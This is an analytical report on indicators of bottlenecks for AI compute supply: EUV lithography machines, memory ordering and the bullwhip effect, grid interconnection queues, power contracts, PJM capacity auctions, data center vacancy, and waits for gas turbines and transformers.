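Patel argues that the main limit will move down the supply chain to ASML's EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. He expects power and data centers to be easier to expand. His calculation starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips and counts how many times EUV machines must expose those wafers to light.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
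|---|---|---|
| Exposures for 3 nm logic | 55,000 wafers × 20 exposures | 1.1 million |
| All exposures per gigawatt | add 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory | about 2 million |
| Exposures per machine per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | about 590,000 |
| Machines per gigawatt per year | 2 million / 590,000 | about 3.5 |
| Machines in use by 2030 | 250 to 300 already installed, plus 70 to 100 a year | about 700 |
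| Upper limit on new AI capacity | 700 / 3.5 | 200 GW a year |

The true limit would be lower because phones and PCs need some of the same machines. OpenAI's goal of adding a gigawatt a week would take about a quarter of the 200 GW. Elon Musk wants 100 GW a year, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. Together, these would exceed 200 GW.

Patel thinks ASML can't expand quickly because its own suppliers can't. Each machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss, where perhaps fewer than a thousand specialists work on them. Many of these suppliers remember past slumps and don't believe forecasts of such high demand.

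If Patel is right, ASML's prices may give little warning of a chip shortage. He says the company has never raised them by more than its machines have improved. The 3.5 machines needed to make chips for a gigawatt of data center capacity cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the whole gigawatt, so chip makers could afford to pay far more. Delivery times and ASML's output plans would be better signals.

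One objection is that chip makers could return to older processes that don't need EUV. Patel replies that older chips lose too much time moving data between chips, and cites a roughly twentyfold gap between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell on some inference tasks. But he also says both generations use the same class of manufacturing process, so much of the gap comes from design and networking improvements, some of which engineers could apply to older processes. Patel accepts that companies may use older processes if they are desperate enough for computing.

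Designers could also replace HBM with ordinary DRAM and get three to four times as much memory from each wafer, but it would deliver data much more slowly. An HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same edge of the chip delivers at most about 0.13, so the processor would be idle much of the time. 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically, is more promising and would produce far more memory per exposure. Patel expects it around the end of the decade, after a major refit of the factories.

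The number of exposures could grow faster than the calculation assumes. Patel deliberately left out improvements in machine speed, and ASML said in July that its EUV output would rise about 30 percent in 2027. A 30 percent rise from a base of 70 machines would bring the total to about 90, compared with Patel's forecast of 80.

Patel's limit also applies to the whole industry, not to a single training run. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest run of 2030 will use 4 to 16 GW, which is at most 8 percent of one year's output at that limit. Lithography might therefore make frontier training more expensive long before it capped the size of the largest runs.

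### The bullwhip effect

Orders for chips and memory are an early signal because they come before production, but they can overstate demand. Buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need, and each supplier may then add a margin when ordering parts. Small changes in final demand can therefore become large swings in orders further up the supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

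In an illustrative example, ten cloud companies each need 100 units of memory a quarter, but makers can supply only 800 in total. The makers fill 80 percent of every order, so each company orders 125, hoping to receive 100. Total orders reach 1,250, of which the makers can fill only 64 percent, so the companies have a reason to order even more. New factories later raise supply to 1,200. The companies now receive more than they need, so they cut their total orders to 700 until they have used up the excess. Orders have fallen by 44 percent, although the companies still use 1,000 units a quarter.

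Over-ordering is hard to detect while it is happening, as Nvidia's purchase commitments show. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, attributed the increase mainly to memory. Higher memory prices and longer contracts would both raise the total without adding any chips. The commitments are binding, which makes them more credible than orders a buyer can cancel, but they don't rule out over-ordering, since a company may discover that it bought too much only when the components arrive.

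Memory supply signals can reverse within months, as they did in 2026 for flash, which stores data in solid-state drives. In August the manufacturer SanDisk said that it would still be rationing flash after 2027, and in October TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter. By November 25, TrendForce was forecasting a surplus, with prices flat or down by up to 5 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and falling from the second quarter, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

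IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reported that some cloud companies had begun cutting orders for server memory and storage in the fourth quarter. Other cloud companies quickly took the DRAM they gave up, but nobody replaced the lost flash orders. Flash output was also growing strongly, so over-ordering is at most part of the explanation.

DRAM buyers were becoming more cautious too. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reported TrendForce's finding that companies were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. They were worried about US policy on data centers, possible changes in Nvidia's financing of neoclouds, and restrictions on where advanced chips could go.

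Because suppliers know that customers exaggerate their orders, they may plan for too little demand. Patel describes a chain in which OpenAI and Anthropic need a certain amount of computing, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and some of its suppliers build for only half. Suppliers can therefore build too few factories even when orders exceed real demand.

### How early and how reliable

Factory construction is the earliest signal of chip supply. A memory factory not started by the end of 2026 will almost certainly not supply chips in 2027, however high prices rise. Construction plans are therefore a good guide to makers' maximum output, but a poor guide to demand.

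TSMC's revenue gives much less notice. Factories make logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. TSMC takes about ten days to publish its revenue, and smoothing the data with a three-month average adds another month, which leaves ten weeks' notice at best. Epoch AI's sales estimate comes later still. Its October figures relied on Nvidia results for a quarter that had ended in July, so the estimate is better for confirming a change than for predicting one.

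Memory prices gave some warning in 2026, surging in January about two months before H100s and B200s became nearly impossible to rent. They are less dependable near a peak, because flash prices can still be rising quickly a few months before a surplus.

Prices are more useful alongside shipment volumes. If memory prices keep rising and shipments barely grow, as at Micron in the spring, supply is probably still the limit. If shipments rise while prices fall, the shortage is probably easing. Memory makers publish both figures only once a quarter, and few separate HBM from other memory in enough detail to show what AI chip designers are getting.

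## Grid connection queues and the price of power

A finished chip needs a building with electricity, and most data centers draw theirs from the public grid. News reports about grid backlogs often confuse two interconnection queues. Power plants and batteries wait in the generator queue for permission to supply the grid. Data centers, factories and other large consumers wait in the load queue for permission to draw from it. New supply from a long generator queue could eventually relieve a power shortage, while new demand from a long load queue could make one worse.

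The generator and load queues are especially easy to confuse in Texas, where they were almost the same size in late May 2026. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* put the generator queue at 452 GW and the load queue at 438 GW.

### From request to connection

The developer of a power plant applies for a grid connection to the regional grid operator or a utility, which studies whether nearby lines and substations can carry the extra power and estimates the cost of any upgrades. If the developer accepts its share of that cost, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, which a plant must have before it can connect. Construction of the plant and the upgrades can then begin. The developer also needs land, permits, equipment, financing and usually a buyer for the power, and failing to get any of these can end the project.

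A data center developer usually applies to the local utility for a grid connection. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, for example, first asks for a formal request and a one-time fee. It then studies a group of requests together, prepares a plan for serving each site, and offers a contract with financial commitments. Once the customer signs, the utility builds the lines and substations the site needs. The data center may take several more years to reach its full demand as its owner installs chips.

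In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT also reviews large loads. It introduced central reviews because more customers were asking for faster connections, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) divides projects by stage. Some have approved planning studies, some have permission to switch on but are not yet operating, and some are already drawing power.

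ERCOT will soon study connection requests in batches, under rules that Texas regulators approved in June 2026, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). Batch studies can show how several data centers would affect the same lines, while a study of a single project can be out of date as soon as another developer applies nearby.

### How many projects get through

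Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, publishes the standard annual count of the generator queue. *Queued Up* (2025) found about 10,300 projects waiting at the end of 2024, with a combined capacity of roughly 2,290 GW. The 2026 edition found 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. That was 10 percent less than a year earlier and below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023.

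The queue shrank mainly because developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025. Of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had been withdrawn. Even after signing an interconnection agreement, more than 40 percent of projects withdrew. About 536 GW of the current queue has a signed or draft agreement, so much of that capacity may never be built.

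Many of the 2025 withdrawals probably had little to do with data centers. *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data*, by Interconnection.fyi, a data company that works with the laboratory on the study, links them partly to changes in US tax law. Large groups of projects in the central United States also reached deadlines at which developers had to commit or withdraw.

The mix of plants is more informative than the total. Gas projects grew by 86 percent in 2025 to 253 GW, while solar, storage and wind each fell by 16 to 19 percent. Gas plants can run around the clock, as data centers do, so developers may be responding to AI demand. But the loss of tax credits for renewable energy would also have shifted the mix toward gas, and developers can apply without having secured a turbine.

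Load queues have no comparable record of completions, because they were small until a few years ago. ERCOT's queue has grown fastest. It grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, when data centers made up about 77 percent of it, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By early April 2026 it had passed 410 GW. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes that jump to a wave of requests from a single utility, Oncor.

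Very little of this load exists yet. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a compilation of ERCOT's slides, lists 9,042 MW approved to switch on as of March 2026, of which 3,883 MW was operating. The site calculates that 0.9 percent of the requested load is operating. Most of the requests were less than 18 months old and had not had time to succeed or fail, so this figure is not a completion rate. A fair test would follow the requests made in one year until nearly all had connected or withdrawn, as Berkeley Lab does for generators.

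PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers an area from New Jersey to Illinois, including the data centers of northern Virginia. Its utilities report the large loads they expect, and PJM adds these to its own forecast. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), from the federal energy regulator FERC, cites a PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW. These forecasts can change quickly. ComEd, the utility serving Chicago, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had reported a year earlier.

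### Why length misleads

Analysts often estimate a wait from the length of a queue:

average wait ≈ queue length / rate at which requests leave

If a queue holds 60 GW and 12 GW leaves each year, the average wait is five years. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds only if the queue stays about the same size. It also counts every departure, including withdrawals.

The generator queue shows how much that second point matters. In the first half of 2026, developers withdrew 245 GW and added 224 GW, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). The queue ended June at 1,919 GW, down 3.5 percent, so about another 49 GW must have left, mostly through completed plants or corrections to the data. That brings total departures to about 294 GW in six months, or 588 GW a year, which gives an average wait of 3.3 years under the formula. But Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025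 queue changes* found that plants that started operating in 2025 had waited a median of 5.9 years. The formula gives a shorter time because it includes the many projects that leave early, unbuilt.

The formula does not work for the load queue in Texas, because the queue grew far too fast. If ERCOT connected 4 GW a year, a queue of 438 GW would imply a wait of about 110 years, which no developer expects.

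Duplicate requests cause a different error. A developer that wants one data center may apply at several sites and build at whichever gets power first. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many Texas requests as "phantom" loads from hyperscalers shopping among sites. If every real project applies at four sites, 60 GW of requests represents 15 GW of need. A grid that can connect 12 GW a year could meet that need in 15 months, although the size of the queue suggests five years.

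Duplicate applications also make the queue grow when connections become harder to get. A developer that expects one utility to be slow has more reason to apply to others, just as memory buyers place larger orders when makers ration supply. A longer queue may therefore be good evidence that developers are worried about power without being a reliable measure of how much they need. Analysts can't correct for duplicates by dividing by a standard number, because nobody outside the companies knows how many sites each project has applied for. Texas has passed a law aimed at duplicate applications.

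Even the total for generators varies by publisher. S&P Global (2026) tracked 1,740 GW in June 2026, 179 GW less than Interconnection.fyi reported for the end of that month. A change of a few percent between one publisher's figure and another's is therefore not evidence that the queue has grown or shrunk.

### AEP Ohio's queue before and after its tariff

The best evidence on speculative requests comes from AEP Ohio, which stopped accepting new data centers in 2023 because it was overwhelmed. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers had expressed interest in a total of 30 GW, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. AEP Ohio's total peak demand in recent years was only 8 to 10.5 GW, according to Evans's *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

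In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator, the PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to introduce a separate tariff, or set of prices and terms, for data centers. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* describes the terms. A customer that wants more than 25 MW must sign a 12-year contract and pay minimum charges that rise over the first four years. Leaving early costs three years of payments. Customers without strong credit must post collateral equal to half of the minimum charges.

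| Stage | Data center load |
|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | over 30,000 MW |
| Formal study requests, with a fee | 13,023 MW at 36 sites |
| Contracts signed under the tariff by February 2026 | 5,642 MW |

More than half of the load dropped out of the queue when developers had to pay for a study, and more than half of the remainder dropped out when they had to sign a contract. About 19 percent of the original load remained.

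AEP itself overestimated the load that would come from the queue, even after the first cut. In a September 2025 presentation to PJM, AEP (2025) multiplied the 13.0 GW of study requests by 85 percent, the share of contracted power that customers must pay for, and put 11.1 GW into the forecast. Applying the same 85 percent to the contracts that customers later signed gives 4.8 GW, less than half as much.

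The Ohio Manufacturers' Association had argued that AEP's 13 GW forecast was at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Its members pay part of the cost of serving new load, so they had an interest in a lower forecast, but the signed contracts totaled even less than the association had estimated.

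Some of the missing 24 GW may have been real demand. A small developer might have had a real project and customers but been unable to post the collateral, in which case capital was its limit. Others may have moved to states with easier terms. The tariff therefore measures only how much load customers would commit to on AEP Ohio's conditions, not all the power AI companies want.

The 5.6 GW also leaves out 12.2 GW of contracts that AEP Ohio signed before the tariff. In total, AEP Ohio has 17.9 GW of data center load under agreement, well above its existing peak demand. Even without the speculative requests, demand could for years exceed what the local grid can supply. Applying Ohio's 19 percent survival rate to ERCOT's queue in Texas would give about 82 GW, but the rate may not hold there because the two queues have had different rules, fees and applicants.

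### New federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate sales to final customers. Data centers don't fit clearly under either jurisdiction. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked FERC to standardize how large loads connect. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators, which together serve nearly two-thirds of US demand, to justify their existing rules or propose changes. ERCOT is outside most of FERC's authority and has its own rules.

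The FERC orders summarised in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) define a large load as a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts. FERC suggested finishing studies in 60 to 90 days and requiring larger financial commitments as a project advances, to discourage speculative requests. Customers would also have to help pay for grid upgrades if they cancelled or used less power than planned. Data centers willing to reduce their demand at busy times could get service earlier.

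The rules for connecting data centers to PJM's grid remain uncertain. PJM wanted to connect new data centers that brought no new power supply, provided it could cut them off first during a shortage. FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9, saying it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Two small parts of the plan survived (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *Strike Two*).

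On November 16, grid operators responded to the June orders. PJM proposed to study loads and generators together in a one-year review, according to Utility Dive's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). A joint review makes sense where a developer plans a data center and a power plant near each other, because they may need fewer new lines together than separately. POWER's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026) found five different approaches, so queue figures from different regions will remain hard to compare.

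The new rules will also make each region's figures hard to compare with its earlier ones. When a grid operator introduces deposits, its queue may shrink, as AEP Ohio's did, even if no AI company has changed its plans. An analyst who missed the rule change would mistake the drop for a collapse in demand. FERC also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing agreements, so older and newer requests may sit in the same queue under different terms for several years.

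### What a power contract shows

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular plant or seller. PPAs are more credible than connection requests because buyers commit money. But they are harder to interpret, since a company may sign one to get power sooner, meet a clean-energy target or protect itself from price rises.

The most widely used price index comes from LevelTen Energy, which runs an online marketplace for power purchase agreements and publishes quarterly prices for wind and solar power in North America. Its headline figure is the 25th percentile of developers' offers. These are asking prices, and the index excludes the large nuclear and gas deals that companies negotiate in private. Import tariffs or the loss of a tax credit can also raise the index. A higher LevelTen price is therefore weak evidence that AI companies are short of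 power.

Individual deals provide better clues. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that its owner, Constellation, would restart. About 14 months later, Microsoft's chief executive said the company had chips it couldn't plug in. The deal looks like an early warning of that shortage, but an ambiguous one, because Constellation planned the restart for 2028, too late to ease the 2025 shortage, and Microsoft may have wanted nuclear power to help meet its public goal of removing more carbon than it emits.

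Meta's June 2025 agreement with Constellation's Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois fits a clean-energy goal better than an urgent need for power. The plant was already running, and the contract mainly replaced a state subsidy that was due to expire. It may have prevented a closure, but it added little new power. For its largest data center, in Louisiana, Meta relied on three new gas plants that the utility Entergy planned to build. Gas doesn't help a company cut its emissions, so that choice is stronger evidence that Meta needed a large, steady supply soon.

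| Feature of the deal | Suggests a need for early power | Suggests a clean-energy goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | new, enlarged or restarted | already running |
| Location | near the data center | anywhere on the grid |
| Delivery | timed to the opening of the data center | unrelated to any one data center |
| Fuel | any, including gas | wind, solar or nuclear |

Many deals have features from both columns. In October 2026, Google and Constellation agreed on 890 MW of new nuclear supply, according to the investor newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). Buying new supply suggests concern about a shortage, but nuclear power also serves Google's climate goals. The delivery dates would help separate the two motives, since a company that needs power in 2027 gains little from a plant that opens in the 2030s.

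Getting power early can be worth a large premium to a company whose equipment would otherwise sit idle. For a data center that uses 1 MW around the clock, a premium of $40 per megawatt-hour adds about $350,000 a year ($40 × 8,760 hours). Leaving that megawatt's equipment idle costs nearly $8 million a year on Epoch AI's cost model, so avoiding one idle year would cover the premium for more than 20 years, ignoring interest. The saving is smaller for a company that can delay its chip purchases or use the chips at another site.

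Because companies could afford to pay so much, the contract price usually understates what early power is worth to them. Competition among sellers may keep the price near the cost of generation even when buyers are desperate. Buyers' willingness to accept unusual terms, such as paying for a reactor's restart, can be a better indicator of that worth than the price.

### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available during a future year starting in June, and customers can offer to cut their demand when needed. PJM pays the winners for this capacity on top of what they earn from selling electricity. It discounts each plant for the risk that it will be unavailable when needed, so a 1,000 MW plant with an 80 percent rating counts as 800 MW. The auction price should rise when supply is tight compared with the demand PJM expects.

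| Year of supply | Auction | Price per MW per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | December 2022 | $29 |
| 2025–26 | July 2024 | $270 |
| 2026–27 | July 2025 | $329 (price cap) |
| 2027–28 | December 2025 | $333 (price cap) |
| 2028–29 | July 2026 | price cap |

The ninefold jump in PJM's capacity price in July 2024 was one of the earlier public warnings of a power shortage, coming more than a year before Microsoft admitted it had idle chips. AI was only part of the cause. Some plants had closed, and PJM had changed its reliability ratings, which reduced the capacity many plants could offer.

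A political agreement to protect consumers capped the price, so it could not rise any further however scarce capacity became. The amount of capacity that PJM failed to buy became a better signal of scarcity. The auction for 2027–28 fell 6,623 MW short of what PJM needed to meet its reliability standard, a gap that FERC (2026) also noted in a June order. The next auction secured 138,318 MW (PJM, 2026), and the shortfall grew (Howland, 2026). Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told Howland that the result showed the system was failing to bring in new supply.

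A shortfall in reserves means that PJM will have a smaller margin for extreme weather and plant failures than it wants. It does not necessarily mean that there will be a blackout or that data centers will be refused a connection. PJM or its utilities might respond by delaying new loads, accepting more risk, or asking existing customers to use less power at busy times.

The accuracy of the shortfall estimate also depends on the demand forecast. In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve an emergency purchase of extra capacity, citing data center demand that could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of large loads. By early November,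 Jefferies analysts thought PJM might buy as little as 630 MW instead of the original 6,800 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

That is a fall of 91 percent in three months, which is too short a time to build 6 GW of power plants, so part of the apparent shortage had existed only in the forecasts. Analysts also shouldn't treat a long load queue and a high capacity price as independent evidence, because speculative requests can enter a utility's forecast, raise the demand that PJM expects and so push up the auction price.

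Capacity is cheap for AI companies. At $333 per MW per day, it costs about $120,000 per MW a year, or 1.5 percent of the yearly cost of the equipment it would supply. A record capacity price therefore does little to discourage data center construction, but it is a sign that the grid's physical margin is thin and that households, which pay the same price, may mount political opposition.

### Rents and vacancy for powered space

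Many data center owners rent out space with power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. The owners usually quote rent in dollars per kilowatt per month. These rents should show a shortage of powered sites more directly than chip rents do. Property brokers such as CBRE publish rents and vacancy rates about twice a year. CBRE put vacancy in the largest US markets at a record low of 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025, a few months before Microsoft's admission.

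Vacancy can fall even while supply is growing quickly. In an illustrative market of 4,000 MW, 80 MW is empty, so the vacancy rate is 2 percent. Builders then finish another 1,000 MW that tenants reserved years earlier. The same 80 MW is empty, but the rate drops to 1.6 percent (80 / 5,000). An analyst who looked only at vacancy would think the market had tightened, although tenants had gained a quarter more space.

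The vacancy rate is also a weak indicator for frontier training. No developer could train a frontier model in 80 MW scattered among dozens of buildings, so the largest tenants reserve whole sites before construction. Hyperscalers also build many of their own sites, which brokers exclude from the rate. CBRE's standard rent is for tenants that need 250 to 500 kilowatts, less than a fiftieth of the power that Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B used. The share of unfinished space that tenants have already reserved is more relevant to large developers and gives an earlier signal.

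A finished data center standing empty for lack of power is much stronger evidence that electricity is scarce than low vacancy, which may also reflect a shortage of workers, land or cooling equipment. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that two completed data centers in Santa Clara, California, with a combined capacity of nearly 100 MW, stood empty because the local utility could not yet supply them. Brokers could help identify such cases by listing finished buildings that are waiting for a connection separately from other empty space.

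Rents can also stay high during a surplus of chips. A start-up that sublets its servers still occupies the space, so the building remains fully leased.

### How early and how reliable

Capacity auctions set prices furthest in advance. The July 2026 auction covered a year that starts almost two years later, which is enough time to install batteries or arrange for customers to cut their demand, but rarely enough to build a large power plant. However, PJM has held only one or two auctions a year, and the forecast used in each one can be badly out of date within months, as the revisions of autumn 2026 show.

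Generator queues also concern supply several years away. Berkeley Lab publishes its figures about six months after the year they describe, so a surge of applications in January can take 18 months to appear, though commercial trackers are faster. Waiting times for completed plants lag the most. Plants that opened in 2025 joined the queue in about 2019 or 2020, so their waits reflect the old rules, and a shorter wait under the new rules will take years to show up.

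ERCOT updates its load queue roughly monthly, but the total contains too many duplicates to measure demand. Projects near the end of the process are a more useful indicator. In March 2026, 9,042 MW of load in Texas had approval to switch on, but only 3,883 MW was drawing power. Permission to connect was no longer holding back the remaining 5.2 GW or so. Some of those projects were probably still adding equipment on schedule, and others may have been waiting for chips, buildings or customers. If this gap kept widening while other data centers waited for approval, it would suggest that the approved sites were short of something besides power.

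Signed contracts with collateral deserve the most weight among the demand signals. They can appear several years before the data center needs the power, and AEP Ohio's customers would lose a lot of money if they backed out. But the contracts are spread across state regulators' files and use different terms, so nobody can yet add them into a reliable national total.

These measures describe regions, but a frontier training run depends on a few very large sites. Colossus 2 grew to nearly a gigawatt within 16 months, partly by using gas turbines, while the median new power plant spent more than five years in the queue. A well-funded developer can often find one good site in a region where most applicants are stuck. A regional shortage will therefore slow the spread of AI data centers and raise costs for everyone on the grid before it limits the largest run.

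## Waiting times for turbines and transformers

A data center with permission to connect to the grid still needs machinery to make its electricity or bring it in. A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator. Transformers lower the voltage, first from that of a transmission line to that of the site's cables, and then to one that servers can use. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, directs current around the site and cuts it off when something fails.

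The wait for this equipment is often a better sign of a shortage than its price, because the equipment is cheap compared with the computing it serves. GE Vernova (2026), a turbine maker, told a March conference that it could sell $200 million to $300 million of transformers and switchgear for each gigawatt of data center. That is about 1 percent or less of Epoch AI's estimates of what a gigawatt costs to build.

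### Why factories expand slowly

GE Vernova is adding capacity inside its existing plants, which limits its losses if orders stop coming. In December 2025, it described about 200 new machines for that year and another 200 for 2026, largely for its factory in Greenville, South Carolina (GE Vernova, 2025). A new labor contract allowed normal weekend shifts, and a French plant would add 2 GW a year of an older, less efficient turbine. By July 2026, the company had reached an annual rate of 20 GW and planned to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, using customers' deposits to pay for the expansion (GE Vernova, 2026).

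Large transformers are harder to mass-produce. In *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of*, Kahn describes them as custom, hand-wound machines that weigh hundreds of tons. They also need a special magnetic steel, which Kahn says costs 75 percent more than before the pandemic.

A contract caused part of the American transformer shortage. A joint venture called Prolec had the exclusive right to sell GE Vernova's transformers in North America, and it could supply them only from its North American factories. GE Vernova bought out its partner in February 2026 and later said its plants in India and Turkey could now serve the region (GE Vernova, 2026). In the first half of the year, it took $800 million of US transformer orders for its factories abroad. Switchgear output can grow faster. The company shipped about 9,000 units of one common type in 2025 and planned 10,500 for 2026.

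### One order book, several waits

A buyer can hold a place in a turbine maker's production queue with a firm order or a slot reservation. A reservation often requires a deposit of 20 to 25 percent of the contract price, but the buyer may still lack a site, a fuel supply or a construction company. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in March that reservations took 6 to 18 months to become orders.

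In July 2026, GE Vernova had 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations. An analyst could estimate very different waits depending on whether they count the reservations.

| Measure | Basis | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Firm orders only | 53 GW / 20 GW a year | 2.7 |
| Delivery time Strazik gave in March | company statement | about 3 |
| Orders and reservations, planned output | output rising to 30 GW a year by 2030 | about 4.6 |
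| First year with much unsold output | 2031 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Orders and reservations, current output | 116 GW / 20 GW a year | 5.8 |

The two shortest waits apply to customers who already have orders. A new customer also has to wait behind the reservations, unless some of them lapse. Dividing orders and reservations by current output overstates the new customer's wait because the factories are expanding, and using a single quarter's shipments can overstate it further. GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter, which would imply a wait of nearly ten years.

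The most distant booking can also mislead, because a customer that books a slot for 2032 may just have a site that won't be ready sooner. GE Vernova sold slots for 2032 in the third quarter, according to Ehsan's *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (2026). But in July it had expected to end the year with only a little over half of its 2031 output sold. The first year with plenty of open slots is a better guide. That year did move later, since in December 2025 GE Vernova still had about 10 GW to sell for 2029.

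Strazik said that large turbines arrive after about three years but that customers can't put them into service for about five. If construction takes that long, a plant may not open any earlier when its turbine arrives a year sooner.

A turbine reservation is more credible than a request for a grid connection because it requires such a large deposit, but it can still overstate demand. Patel says people who foresaw the shortage bought up turbine capacity between 2023 and 2025 and now charge developers a premium for it. According to Patel, Google has also paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, so some reservations reflect plans that could change before delivery.

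### Orders and prices in 2026

GE Vernova's quarterly reports are the clearest record. The starting total comes from GE Vernova (2025), and the early 2026 figures come from GE Vernova (2026).

| Quarter | New orders and reservations (GW) | Total under contract at end (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 9 | 55 |
| Third, 2025 | 12 | 62 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 24 | 83 |
| First, 2026 | 21 | 100 |
| Second, 2026 | 20 | 116 |
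| Third, 2026 | 11 | 122 |

Most of this demand doesn't come directly from AI. In March, data centers accounted for 10 to 15 percent of firm orders and about a third of reservations, or less than a quarter of the total. The company later put the share at about 20 percent. The true share is higher because some utilities also buy turbines to serve data centers. Still, long waits could persist even if AI companies stopped ordering.

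Strazik expects the average price per kilowatt on 2026 orders to be about 50 percent higher than on 2025 orders. Third-quarter orders cost a little over 20 percent more per kilowatt than those of late 2025. Much of the increase therefore seems to have happened by the end of 2025, when prices were already about 25 percent above that year's average (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

A rising order price is weak evidence that demand for turbines is still growing. Small turbines based on aircraft engines cost more per kilowatt, so they raise the average price in quarters when customers order many of them. Orders also include reservations that customers signed 6 to 18 months earlier, at prices that may have reflected the market at that time.

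The other two large makers, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, report on different calendars and in different units. Siemens Energy sold 194 gas turbines in the year to September 2025, up from 100 the year before, and had a backlog of €138 billion across all its businesses at the end of that year. Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it would double its turbine output within two years, having first planned a 30 percent increase. Neither company's figures convert easily into a wait or a price per kilowatt comparable with GE Vernova's.

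Newer suppliers are gaining ground. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) links to a report that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in number of US gas turbine orders. An analyst who follows only the three established makers could miss new capacity.

### The 128-week transformer

Kahn writes that the wait for standard transformers "now" averages 128 weeks, but names no source. The figure matches a survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie for the second quarter of 2025, where it applied to power transformers, the large units in substations. The average for the units that connect power plants to the grid was 144 weeks.

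In 2026, writers were still presenting the 128-week figure as current. Kahn also says demand for high-capacity transformers grew 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, but Wood Mackenzie gave that number for power plant transformers. Demand for substation transformers grew much less.

Waits also vary widely around the average of about two and a half years. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers. A hyperscaler with a standing agreement may wait much less than a small utility that places a single order. Wood Mackenzie's average had already risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to around 120 weeks in 2024. The rise began before the AI boom, which suggests that AI did not start the transformer shortage.

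The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes free monthly producer price indexes, which track what American manufacturers receive for transformers, switchgear and turbines. They appear about two weeks after the month ends. The transformer index rose by more than half between early 2020 and 2024, which confirms that the shortage affected actual sale prices as well as quoted waits.

However, the indexes aim to record prices when goods ship, not when customers order them. A turbine ordered in 2026 and delivered in 2030 will mostly affect the index in 2030, so even a newly published index can reflect prices agreed years earlier. The indexes also exclude imports, which supply most of the large transformers that US utilities buy. Expensive steel or copper can raise the transformer index even when factories have spare capacity.

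### Do these waits limit AI?

Kahn argues that the main shortage has moved from chips to power equipment. Kahn cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40 percent of AI data centers will be short of power by 2027, and unnamed developers who say that up to half of planned projects face long delays in connecting to the grid. Grid connections may be delayed for reasons other than missing transformers, so this evidence supports a power shortage better than an equipment shortage.

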